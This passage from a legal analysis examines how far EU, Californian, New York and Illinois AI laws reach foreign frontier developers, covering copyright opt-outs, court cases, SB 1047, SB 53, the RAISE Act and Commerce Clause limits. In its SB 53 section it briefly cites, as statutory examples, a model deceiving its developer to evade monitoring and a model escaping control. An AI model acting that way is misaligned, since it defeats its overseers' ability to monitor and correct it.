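The Wolters Kluwer post also describes three possible solutions from Alexander Peukert, another copyright scholar. Under the "minimalist" solution, the ordinary territorial limits of copyright also apply to the AI Act's duty. Under the "maximalist" solution, the duty applies worldwide. Peukert proposes an "intermediate" solution, in which the duty applies if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks this already follows from the minimalist solution, because scraping a website hosted in the EU has a clear link to EU territory.

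A test based on server location would have arbitrary results. The Singapore company would have to respect the Lyon newspaper's opt-out if the newspaper hosted its website in Frankfurt, but might not have to if the newspaper hosted it in Virginia, even though the publisher and most of its readers would be in France in both cases.

Developers may also train on data that others collected. Common Crawl scrapes the web and LAION prepares datasets, but this work does not make either one a model provider, so the AI Act's copyright duties do not apply to it. Quintais doubts that a developer can ensure opt-outs are effective for material that others have lawfully scraped.

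### The market-access reply

One reply is that the duty is a condition of market access and does not affect whether the copying infringed copyright. Quintais attributes this view to Giuseppe Abbamonte, who calls the duty a "market entry requirement" and derives it from Article 2(1)(a), the provision that applies the Act to foreign providers. The Lyon newspaper could not use the duty to claim damages for copying in the Emirates, but the AI Office could act against the Singapore company for lacking an adequate policy. The animal-testing restrictions in EU cosmetics law similarly place a condition on the sale of a product without extending EU law to every foreign laboratory.

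According to the Wolters Kluwer post, Stieper and Denger conclude that the EU's copyright directives take direct effect against private companies outside the EU. Eleonora Rosati argues that EU law can apply to copying abroad if the copying is "functionally" essential to training a model that people in the EU use. Quintais responds that copyright law treats mining works and supplying the finished model as separate acts, and that the AI Act itself distinguishes training from placing on the market.

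Quintais seems to be right about these larger claims. If selling a model in the EU brought all the earlier copying under EU copyright law, copyright owners could sue over acts that were lawful where they took place, and nothing in Article 53(1)(c) provides for this. His case against Abbamonte's version is weaker, because he accepts that breaching the recital, even if it became binding, would violate only the AI Act, not copyright law, which is largely what a market-access condition means.

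Even without the recital, Article 53(1)(c) requires the Singapore company to have a copyright policy, because the duty applies to every provider. But the article does not settle what the policy must cover.

On a narrow reading, a policy to comply with EU copyright law need only require what that law requires, which is nothing for copying done wholly abroad. A provider that did all its copying abroad could then satisfy the duty with a document that did not affect its training. On a wider reading, the article's specific mention of opt-outs creates a duty to respect them everywhere. This is technically possible, since a crawler can read a website's opt-out notice as easily from outside the EU as from inside it. Where an article permits two readings, a court can legitimately use a recital to choose between them.

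On balance, the wider reading is better, because it gives the duty some content for the foreign providers that the Act expressly covers. But the article refers to opt-outs made under the copyright directive, and it's doubtful what force these have where the directive does not apply. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* takes the wider view that Article 53(1)(c) requires compliance with EU copyright rules wherever a provider trains. About seven months after his blog post, Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, still listed the reach of the copyright provisions among the most prominent uncertainties in the Act.

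He sees more promise in voluntary commitments. The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from November 2024, would have committed signatories to check whether their data suppliers had respected opt-outs, including when those suppliers worked abroad. A company can promise to follow EU standards in the Emirates without any change in the territorial scope of copyright, though it can also decline to sign.

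### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice received its first case on generative AI from a Hungarian court. Like Company, which runs several websites in Hungary, claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini copied them again when it answered users. Two of the Hungarian court's four questions are whether training involves reproducing the articles and, if so, whether the exception for text and data mining allows it.

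On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who gives the Court independent advice before the judges decide, recommended leaving both questions unanswered. He considered them hypothetical and therefore inadmissible (Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), Szpunar reasoned that nothing in the case supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers.

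Szpunar nevertheless discussed the training questions to assist the Court, but warned that some of his views on them were provisional. Hannes Snellman and SCL report that, in his view, the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works unless the owners have opted out. This makes opt-outs more important, because they are an owner's main way to refuse permission.

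Part of the opinion addresses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, the same territorial issue that divides the commentators on recital 106. The Court will not need to resolve it if it accepts that the training questions are inadmissible.

Szpunar does consider territory relevant to the admissible questions, which concern Gemini's answers. When a user asks about the news, Gemini can retrieve an article from a publisher's website and use it in the answer. He thinks EU law may regulate this use without violating the principle of territoriality. A publisher may therefore have a claim over a chatbot's answers whatever the Court decides about training. The opinion does not bind the Court, which will probably rule in the coming months, according to Business Standard's *Google Gemini may infringe publishers' rights, EU court adviser says*.

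### Private claims and regulatory duties

Getty's import claim relied on a link with the market, and it failed for a reason other than where the copying happened. The case therefore doesn't show that Getty would have succeeded under a market-based rule.

| | Getty's training claim | Getty's import claim | AI Act copyright policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Connecting factor** | Copying in the UK | Importing the model into the UK or dealing in it there | Placing the model on the Union market |
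| **Who enforces it** | Copyright owner | Copyright owner | AI Office |
| **What they must show** | The developer copied protected works in the UK | The model is an infringing copy, and the developer knew this or had reason to believe it | The provider has no adequate policy, or does not carry it out |
| **Position in late 2026** | Abandoned and dismissed | Rejected, with an appeal pending | In force, but its scope over training abroad is disputed |

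The two British claims are better compared with each other than with the AI Act, because they involve the same claimant, model and statute. Changing the connecting factor solved Getty's problem with location, but Getty still had to show that the model was an infringing copy.

The AI Office has a much easier task than Getty had, for reasons that have little to do with territory. It does not have to identify any photograph the provider copied, and under Recital 108 of the AI Act it should not check training data work by work. A provider with no copyright policy breaches the Act even if it has infringed no one's copyright, and having a good policy does not mean it hasn't infringed. A copyright owner who wins in court can obtain damages and an order to stop the infringement, whereas a fine under the AI Act does not compensate the owner.

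Private claims can also succeed when training happens abroad. On 31 July 2026 a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, against the music generator Suno. Suno had trained its model in the United States. Reed Smith reports that the court found an infringing copy in the model itself, because the model had memorised songs and was running on German servers. This finding distinguishes the case from Getty's, and it meant that an infringement had occurred in Germany wherever the training took place.

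Accounts differ on how far the ruling reaches the American training. According to Reed Smith, the court accepted jurisdiction over acts in the United States on a basis open only to collecting societies such as GEMA, so most copyright owners could not use it. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* emphasises that the effects occurred in the EU, through a platform that Europeans could use. On that reasoning, copyright claims could reach about as far as a market trigger. The difference would matter to the Singapore company, which has customers in Germany but no servers there. Suno has said it will appeal.

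## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California should find it easier than most places to regulate frontier developers, because so many are based there. Its legislature has passed two bills on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Both bills identify developers by the size of their training runs. Neither has a clause on what a developer must do in California to be covered.

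### Duties before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The Singapore company's run, on 100,000 chips for 87 days, uses about 209 million chip-hours, so it would exceed the $100 million threshold at any price above 48 cents per chip-hour.

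Before it began to train such a model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control
- write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown
- make senior staff responsible for following the protocol
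- publish the protocol, with any necessary redactions, and send it to California's Attorney General

The tests had to look for "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep detailed test results and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use or release the model. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

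SB 1047's early duties were timed less awkwardly than the AI Act's. The bill defined a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, so the Singapore company would have become one when its run began on 1 March, and its protocol would have been due just before. Under the AI Act, its notification is due months before it becomes a provider.

SB 1047 also regulated anyone who operated a computing cluster, defined as a set of connected machines with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, record how the customer paid, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the machines, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut off the customer's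 training promptly. Penalties for operators were up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million in total for related violations.

These rules would have given California some control over foreign developers that rented chips in the state, since it could easily have enforced them against the data centre's operator. The Singapore company's Emirati cluster is a harder case. If its chips sustain 40 percent of their maximum speed, its theoretical maximum is exactly 10^20 operations a second, so it fits the definition. The bill did not limit the duties to clusters in California.

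### A missing link

The definition of a developer did not mention California either. The operative text used "in the state" only to define critical infrastructure, as assets whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, health or safety there. That affected only which cyberattacks counted as critical harms. Taken literally, SB 1047 covered a company that trained its models in the Emirates and sold them only in Asia.

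Neither the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, nor the investors who opposed him read it that way. Y Combinator, which funds startups, had written that "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", and that this would encourage developers to leave. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was located. He compared it to the state's data privacy laws. He told Piper (2024) that a developer in Miami, for example, would have to comply unless it was prepared to cut itself off from California.

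A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm also known as a16z, answered that the bill contained no such rule. The firm said the bill could cover a developer that did no business in California, didn't deal with Californians and had no other contact with the state. Its chief legal officer argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so developers could avoid SB 1047 by leaving California.

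Andreessen Horowitz was right about the text of SB 1047. The comparison with privacy law weakens Wiener's case, because the California Consumer Privacy Act expressly covers only companies that do business in the state, and SB 1047 had no equivalent wording. But moving out of California would not necessarily have let developers escape the bill. If a court had to decide what connection to the state was required, it could have chosen sales to Californians just as well as a headquarters or data centre there.

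The legislature passed the final version less than four weeks after the firm's letter, without adding a link.

### Would developers have left?

Opponents predicted that companies and talent would leave California or that developers would withhold models from the state. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) warned that compliance costs would encourage developers to move to other states or countries, and that losing even a few startups could hurt a state budget that relies heavily on capital gains taxes. OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. Zoe Lofgren (2024), a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". She noted that Meta had recently decided to withhold from Europe its advanced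 multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

Whether any of these moves would have worked depends on which connection to California made a company subject to SB 1047, which the bill left unstated. If Wiener was right that doing business in the state was enough, a company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would have kept all its duties as long as it had Californian customers. Fortune (2024) reports that he called the prediction that companies would flee a "tired argument" for this reason. If Andreessen Horowitz was right, the company could have escaped those duties by moving to Austin and still sold its products in Los Angeles.

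Withholding a model from Californians, Lofgren's other worry, would have helped a developer avoid SB 1047 only if it had no other connection to the state. A company that stayed in San Francisco would still have trained and used its models there, and the bill regulated both. Withdrawal might have worked for a developer in Miami or Singapore, but the developer would have lost access to what Wiener described as the fifth-largest economy in the world. Meta's decision shows that a developer will sometimes accept such a loss, at least for one group of models.

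The debate about reach was therefore mostly about companies already in California. Wiener needed the bill to cover developers elsewhere so that local ones would gain nothing by leaving. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* had presented an earlier bill, SB 294, as a way to ensure the safe development of AI models "within [California's] borders".

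Andreessen Horowitz gave a different reason for preferring market-based rules. It objected that SB 1047 would regulate developers even if they never sold a model, whereas American technology companies can normally do research and development unregulated until their products reach consumers. Product liability likewise arises only once a company sells or distributes something. A legislator who accepted this argument would impose duties only once a model is placed on the market, so that research stays unregulated, and this reason would still apply if every frontier developer were Californian.

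### The veto

None of the reasons Newsom (2024) gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* concerned territory. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and training compute, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Regulating only the largest could therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

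He did not mention foreign developers or the prediction that companies would leave. He did note that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation. He thought a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

His point about deployment concerned which uses of AI are dangerous, so it was not an argument for a market trigger. A law could apply strict rules to AI in hospitals and none to AI in video games, as he seemed to want, and still cover only developers based in California.

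### What SB 53 requires, and when

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as a much narrower measure than SB 1047 that attempts to carry out the group's recommendations. SB 53 relies on transparency. It has no rules for computing clusters, does not require a shutdown capability and does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

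SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using or intending to use more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The Singapore company has $2 billion in revenue, so it becomes a large frontier developer on the day its training run starts. Neither definition depends on where the developer trains, sells or has its headquarters.

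The duty to publish a safety framework comes first. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased model weights and manages its internal use of its models. This duty follows from being a large frontier developer and needs no separate trigger, so the Singapore company could need a framework from 1 March, six months before its planned European release. It might argue for a slightly later date, because the framework must cover the developer's "frontier models" and a model only becomes one after passing 10^26 operations, which takes this cluster about 29 days. That argument would not help a company that had already trained a frontier model.

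A developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any "material modification", with reasons, within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define the term.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

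SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access given mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate the model. It does not mention California or require the third party to be there. If the Singapore company gives its first customer access in Jakarta, it has deployed the model. On the wording of SB 53, its report is due that day, even if nobody in California can use the model. By contrast, the AI Act's definition of placing on the market depends on supply in the Union.

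Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty doesn't depend on a model's release, so a developer can owe a summary for a model it has never offered to anyone.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Examples include a death caused by loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute does not limit incidents to those that happen in California or harm people there.

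SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Its only wording about place is in the employee protections, which let an employee seek an injunction in any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where the person accused "resides or transacts business". This wording determines which California court can hear the request and does not restrict which developers the law covers.

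Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A foreign laboratory with revenue of $300 million would therefore have to publish a transparency report but would face no civil penalty under the statute for failing to do so.

### California's presumption against extraterritorial application

Californian courts presume that the legislature does not intend its statutes to apply to conduct outside the state, so a court would not necessarily take SB 53's silence about territory to mean that it covers every large training run in the world. Andreessen Horowitz cited two cases in its letter. In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska. In *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), an appeal court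 held that Californian labour law did not protect a non-resident for work she did in other states, although she sometimes worked in California.

The presumption is a rule about what the legislature probably meant, so the legislature can override it. It can do so expressly, or a court may infer the intention from a statute's purpose, subject matter or history. The presumption matters only if the regulated conduct takes place outside California, which has to be decided separately for each duty.

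The transparency report requirement applies to deployment. If the Singapore company sells access to a customer in Los Angeles, it makes the model available to someone in California, and the Attorney General can argue that applying SB 53 is not extraterritorial. The company would answer that its servers are in the Emirates. *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) supports the Attorney General. A brokerage's staff in Georgia had recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them, which was legal in Georgia. The California Supreme Court held that California's stricter privacy law governed such calls, at least for future calls.

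The framework is a less straightforward case because it largely concerns what happens inside a data centre in the Emirates, even though the company publishes it on a website that Californians can read. A court could treat it as information for the public about a product on sale in California, and the legislature's findings refer repeatedly to public trust and transparency.

Internal use is the hardest case. Suppose the company uses a new model for research in the Emirates, has not yet sold it to anyone and sends no summary to California. The Attorney General could argue from SB 53's purpose. The catastrophic risks in the statute include biological attacks, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, and a model in the Emirates could cause any of these in California. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A weaker argument is that the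 violation took place in California because the summary should have arrived there. That reasoning would let a legislature avoid the presumption against extraterritoriality in any statute by requiring people abroad to send a form to the state capital.

The drafting history can support either side. Californian legislators knew how to write a territorial link, since SB 53's digest, which CalMatters reproduces, describes an earlier law that requires developers to publish information about their training data when a system is "made publicly available to Californians". Andreessen Horowitz had also told Wiener in writing that SB 1047 lacked such a link. Its omission from SB 53 could mean that legislators wanted no territorial limit, or that they had local companies in mind and gave little thought to others. New York's legislature avoided this problem by including a reference to the state in the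 RAISE Act. Wiener's statements about "doing business in California" would carry little weight, because courts are wary of relying on one legislator's view of a bill and he was discussing a different bill.

A court would most likely apply SB 53 to a developer that offers frontier models to Californians, at least for those models, but probably not to a developer with no connection to the state.

### Can a Californian court hear the case?

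Even if SB 53 covers the Singapore company, the Attorney General needs a court with personal jurisdiction, which is the power to decide a case against a particular defendant. Under the US Constitution, a state's courts can hear any claim against a company that is incorporated or headquartered in that state. They can hear a claim against any other company only if the company deliberately directed its business at the state and the claim arises from or relates to that business.

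The Singapore company would probably meet the condition on directed business if it advertised to Californians, billed thousands of them each month and sold API access to software firms in San Francisco. Just having a website that Californians can open would not normally be enough, and neither would having a single customer who got around a block. This standard resembles the European test of whether an online seller directs its offer at customers in the Union.

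The US Supreme Court interpreted the required relationship broadly in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). A fatal crash in Montana involved a car that Ford had sold elsewhere, but Ford sold and serviced the same model in the state, and the Court considered that sufficient. A claim that the Singapore company published no transparency report for a model it sells in California relates closely to its business there. A claim about its research in the Emirates with an unreleased model does so only if the Attorney General can show that the research feeds into what the company sells in California.

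Under both the presumption and the rules on personal jurisdiction, California therefore has a good case against the company over a model sold to Californians, but a poor one over a model that the company keeps abroad and does not release.

### Is SB 53 a market-trigger law?

As worded, SB 53 is not a market-trigger law. It does not require a developer to have any connection with California to be covered, whether through training, incorporation or sales. The timing of one important duty does depend on release, but release anywhere in the world triggers that duty and does not determine whether the law covers the developer.

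For a foreign developer with no staff or machines in California, however, the law will probably work much like a market trigger. A court is likely to require some connection with the state, and such a developer's only connection is selling to Californians. Other connections would probably also suffice, unlike under the AI Act's rule for models.

| Developer | Covered by the wording of SB 53? | Likely result in a Californian court |
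|---|---|---|
| Singapore company trains in the Emirates and sells to Californians | Yes | Covered for the models it sells there, doubtful for internal use abroad |
| Singapore company trains in a rented Californian data centre and sells only in Asia | Yes | Probably covered, because the training happens in the state |
| San Francisco company trains in Texas and has released nothing | Yes | Probably covered, at least for what it does in California |
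| Singapore company trains in the Emirates and turns Californian customers away | Yes | Probably not covered |

Under a rule like the AI Act's for models, the San Francisco company would not be a provider, because it has not supplied a model to anyone. If it is a large developer, SB 53 still requires it to publish a framework and report on its internal use of its models.

The Singapore company could probably avoid SB 53 by refusing to serve Californians. But it would be relying on a judge to read that exclusion into the statute, whereas the AI Act's own text excludes a developer that never supplies the EU market.

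## New York's RAISE Act and the constitutional limits on state reach

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of its text comes from SB 53, including the thresholds for training compute and revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical, apart from "a few additional qualifiers" in RAISE.

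Section 1425 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. SB 53 has no such clause, a difference that matters a great deal to foreign developers.

### Three links to New York

Any one of the three links is enough to bring a model under the Act. The clause applies model by model, so the Singapore company could have one model under the Act and another outside it.

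If the company trains a model in a rented data centre near Buffalo, then moves the weights to Singapore and sells access only in Asia, it has still developed the model in New York, even though the model is no longer run there and was never available to New Yorkers. "Developed" therefore includes a training-location trigger, but it also covers more than that. The Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour) towards the 10^26 operations, so a company that did only those in Buffalo would have developed the model partly in New York. Writing the training code in Brooklyn for a cluster in the Emirates might also be enough, because the Act sets no minimum for "in part".

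"Deployed" covers a company that trains and runs its model in the Emirates, has no staff or machines in New York, and sells access to a bank in Manhattan. The Act defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, but doesn't specify where that happens. A court could look at where the developer's servers are or where the customer is. The customer's location seems the better choice, because "operating" already covers a model on New York servers. On that reading, "deployed" is a market trigger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the whole Act as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which is too narrow because it leaves out a developer that only trains there.

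Only "operating" would cover the company if it trained its model in the Emirates and sold only in Asia, but rented servers near Buffalo to answer some of the requests from Tokyo. Its link to New York would be the location of the servers running the finished model. "Operating" also covers a company that trains abroad and uses the model for its own research on New York servers, before anyone outside can buy access.

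RAISE's scope clause doesn't specify who has to be running the model. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights under a licence that forbids use in New York, and blocks downloads from there. Someone in Albany gets a copy from a friend and runs it. The model is now operating in New York despite these restrictions. The European Commission lets a developer avoid this problem by clearly excluding the Union market, but RAISE has no equivalent.

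The drafters were more careful in section 1428. It requires large developers to file a statement about their owners, New York offices and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. That duty applies when the developer *itself* develops, deploys or operates a model in the state, so the Albany user would not trigger it. But the penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. A court would presumably apply the penalty to the same developers.

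The links also arise at different times. The Act can apply during a training run near Buffalo, but if the company trains in the Emirates for a later launch in New York, the model has no link with the state until the launch. If that run began in March and the company opened access to New Yorkers in September, it would need a published safety framework in September but not in March. RAISE mostly avoids the AI Act's problem of duties that fall due before a developer is covered, but New York cannot use the Act to supervise a foreign run in progress.

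### How the clause got into the Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025, had no territorial clause. One section made the bill yield where federal law preempted it, which the Constitution would have required even without that section. The bill also required anyone who set out to become a large developer to publish a safety protocol before training.

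Plural's *S 6953* (2025), a legislative record, dates the last amended print to 9 June, three days before both houses passed the bill. By then, legislators had removed the duty that applied before training and added the scope clause with its current wording.

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance, so "deployed" and "operating" overlapped heavily. The 2026 amendment limited "deploy" to making a model available to third parties. "Operating" is now the only term that covers a developer using a foreign-trained model internally in New York.

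Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), her signature was conditional on an agreement to make chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes these as changes agreed between the governor, legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. Pozza, Scott and White date her signature of the amended version to 27 March 2026.

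| | Bill introduced in March 2025 | Bill passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Amendment of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Link with New York** | None | Model developed, deployed or operating there | The same |
| **Meaning of "deploy"** | Use the model or make it available to others | Use the model or make it available to others | Make it available to others |
| **When the main safety document is due** | Before training for a new large developer, otherwise before deployment | Before deployment | Once the company is a large frontier developer, if the model has a link with New York |
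| **Highest penalty for a first violation** | 5 percent of the compute cost of training | $10 million | $1 million |

When the legislature rewrote the RAISE Act, it kept the scope clause and changed only its section number. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to replace the whole text with California's, and that the compromise replaced much of it. National Law Review quotes the aim of the new revenue threshold as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Uniformity would have been a reason to drop the scope clause, since California's law had no such clause.

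The sponsors' reasons for the bill don't explain the clause, because they would apply equally to a developer in San Francisco or Singapore. A press release from the New York State Senate cited catastrophic risks and the use of *American* models for surveillance in China. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, told IAPP in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that it largely replicated voluntary commitments technology companies had already made. The amendment's findings add that the government and public need accurate, timely information.

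Legislators added the clause to a bill that had contained no territorial limit. It provides that the Act "shall only apply" to models with a link to New York, so they were narrowing the bill's apparent reach. They may have worried about a court challenge, or wanted to make clear that New York was not regulating the whole world. Either motive is more plausible than a late decision to include foreign developers, because the original wording already covered them.

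### Illinois writes the link into one duty

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the bill's first chamber, has no general scope clause. It uses New York's words only in the duty to file a disclosure statement, which applies to a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a model "in whole or in part in this State". Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the same link to the state in the enacted law's disclosure duty.

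Oddly, the law expressly requires a link with Illinois for filing a form with the company's name and address, but not for the safety framework and the annual audit, which begin in 2028 and cost far more. A lawyer for the state could argue that legislators knew how to write a territorial limit and chose not to put one on the audit. The Singapore company would answer that Illinois courts, like Californian ones, presume that statutes don't apply outside the state. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), a consumer fraud case, the Illinois Supreme Court applied that presumption and required the disputed events to have occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The company probably has the better argument, unless it sells to people in Illinois.

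### What the Commerce Clause forbids

The US Constitution limits how far a state law can reach, however the law is worded. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states and with foreign countries. The Supreme Court has long inferred from it that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly bars protectionism, such as a tax that only out-of-state sellers pay.

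*Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) seemed to add a much wider limit. Connecticut required brewers to affirm that their prices there were no higher than in neighbouring states, so a brewer that had posted a Connecticut price could not freely offer a discount in Massachusetts. The Supreme Court struck the law down, writing that a state may not directly control commerce wholly outside its borders. It told courts to consider a law's "practical effect", including what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

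Businesses later cited this language to challenge many kinds of state laws that affected conduct elsewhere. If *Healy* did forbid every such effect, a law that combined a market trigger with duties about training would almost always be unconstitutional when the training happened in another state.

The Court rejected that reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports nearly all its pork, so the costs fell mostly on farmers in states such as Iowa and North Carolina. The producers argued that the ban in effect controlled how people farmed there. All nine justices agreed that such an effect does not make a law almost automatically invalid. They read *Healy* as a case about price rules that deprived other states' businesses and consumers of a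 competitive advantage.

That left the producers with the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a law that treats local and outside businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The grower in *Pike* defeated an Arizona order to pack its cantaloupes inside the state. Complying would have meant building a $200,000 packing plant so that the boxes could carry Arizona's name.

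The pork producers also lost their *Pike* claim, but only by 5–4, and no majority agreed on the reason. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of them, Justice Barrett, still voted against the producers because she saw no way for a judge to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Six justices were willing to keep using *Pike* in cases of this kind, so it remains a threat to state AI laws, though not a large one.

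### How a challenge would run

Suppose the Singapore company, which trains in the Emirates and sells to New Yorkers, sues New York's Attorney General in federal court in January 2027. It should ask the judge to stop the state from applying the Act to its training abroad. A request to strike down the whole Act would almost certainly fail, because the Act is plainly valid for a company that trains in Buffalo and sells in Manhattan.

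The first question is whether the Act discriminates against out-of-state interests, since a law that favours local ones rarely survives. RAISE treats commercial developers alike wherever they are from. But the 2026 amendment exempts academic research only at accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", a limit the 2025 text did not have. A Boston university that trained a frontier model and released it to New Yorkers would have a good complaint, although very few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The Singapore company would not have a good complaint, because it doesn't compete with Columbia as a university, and a court could remove the restriction without touching the rest of the Act.

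The main dispute would be about extraterritoriality. New York's best argument is that a duty triggered by sale in the state resembles California's pork rule. California could ban the sale of pork based on how an Iowa farmer had kept the sow, and RAISE requires less. It lets developers design most of their own safety measures, but requires them to publish and follow those measures. A developer that objects can stay out of New York, as a pork producer can stay out of California.

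The Singapore company's best reply is that New York's law would in practice govern how it works everywhere. A pork producer can keep some sows in larger pens for California and the rest as before, but the company trains one model for everyone. If its framework promises that two people must approve any access to the weights, it has to run its Emirati data centre that way for customers in Jakarta as well. New York can fine the company up to $1 million for breaking that promise and up to $3 million for each later violation.

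New York should win this argument, at least for models sold there. The *Ross* producers alleged that separating pigs through the supply chain was so impractical that California's rule would affect pork sold across the country. The Court still rejected their proposed rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state. The company's point about inseparable training still matters to the size of the burden under *Pike*.

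New York's position is weaker when someone other than the developer brings the model into the state. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), decided after the pork case, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Minnesota law that limited generic drug prices. The law could penalise a manufacturer for a sale to a wholesaler in another state if the drug later reached Minnesota. A developer could make the same argument if its model operated in New York only because a user brought it there without permission, or if it licensed the model in São Paulo and had no part in the licensee's New York launch. But the decision doesn't bind courts in New York, and a price cap interferes with a foreign sale more directly than a disclosure duty does.

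SB 53 is more exposed than RAISE on this point because its wording covers even a release in Jakarta that no Californian can use. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982) as concerning a law that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state. SB 53 fits that description when applied to the Jakarta release. California's Attorney General could avoid the problem by accepting a narrow reading of SB 53 that requires the developer to have some link with California. A court that doubted the statute's validity would have a strong reason to adopt that reading.

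### Would the burden be excessive?

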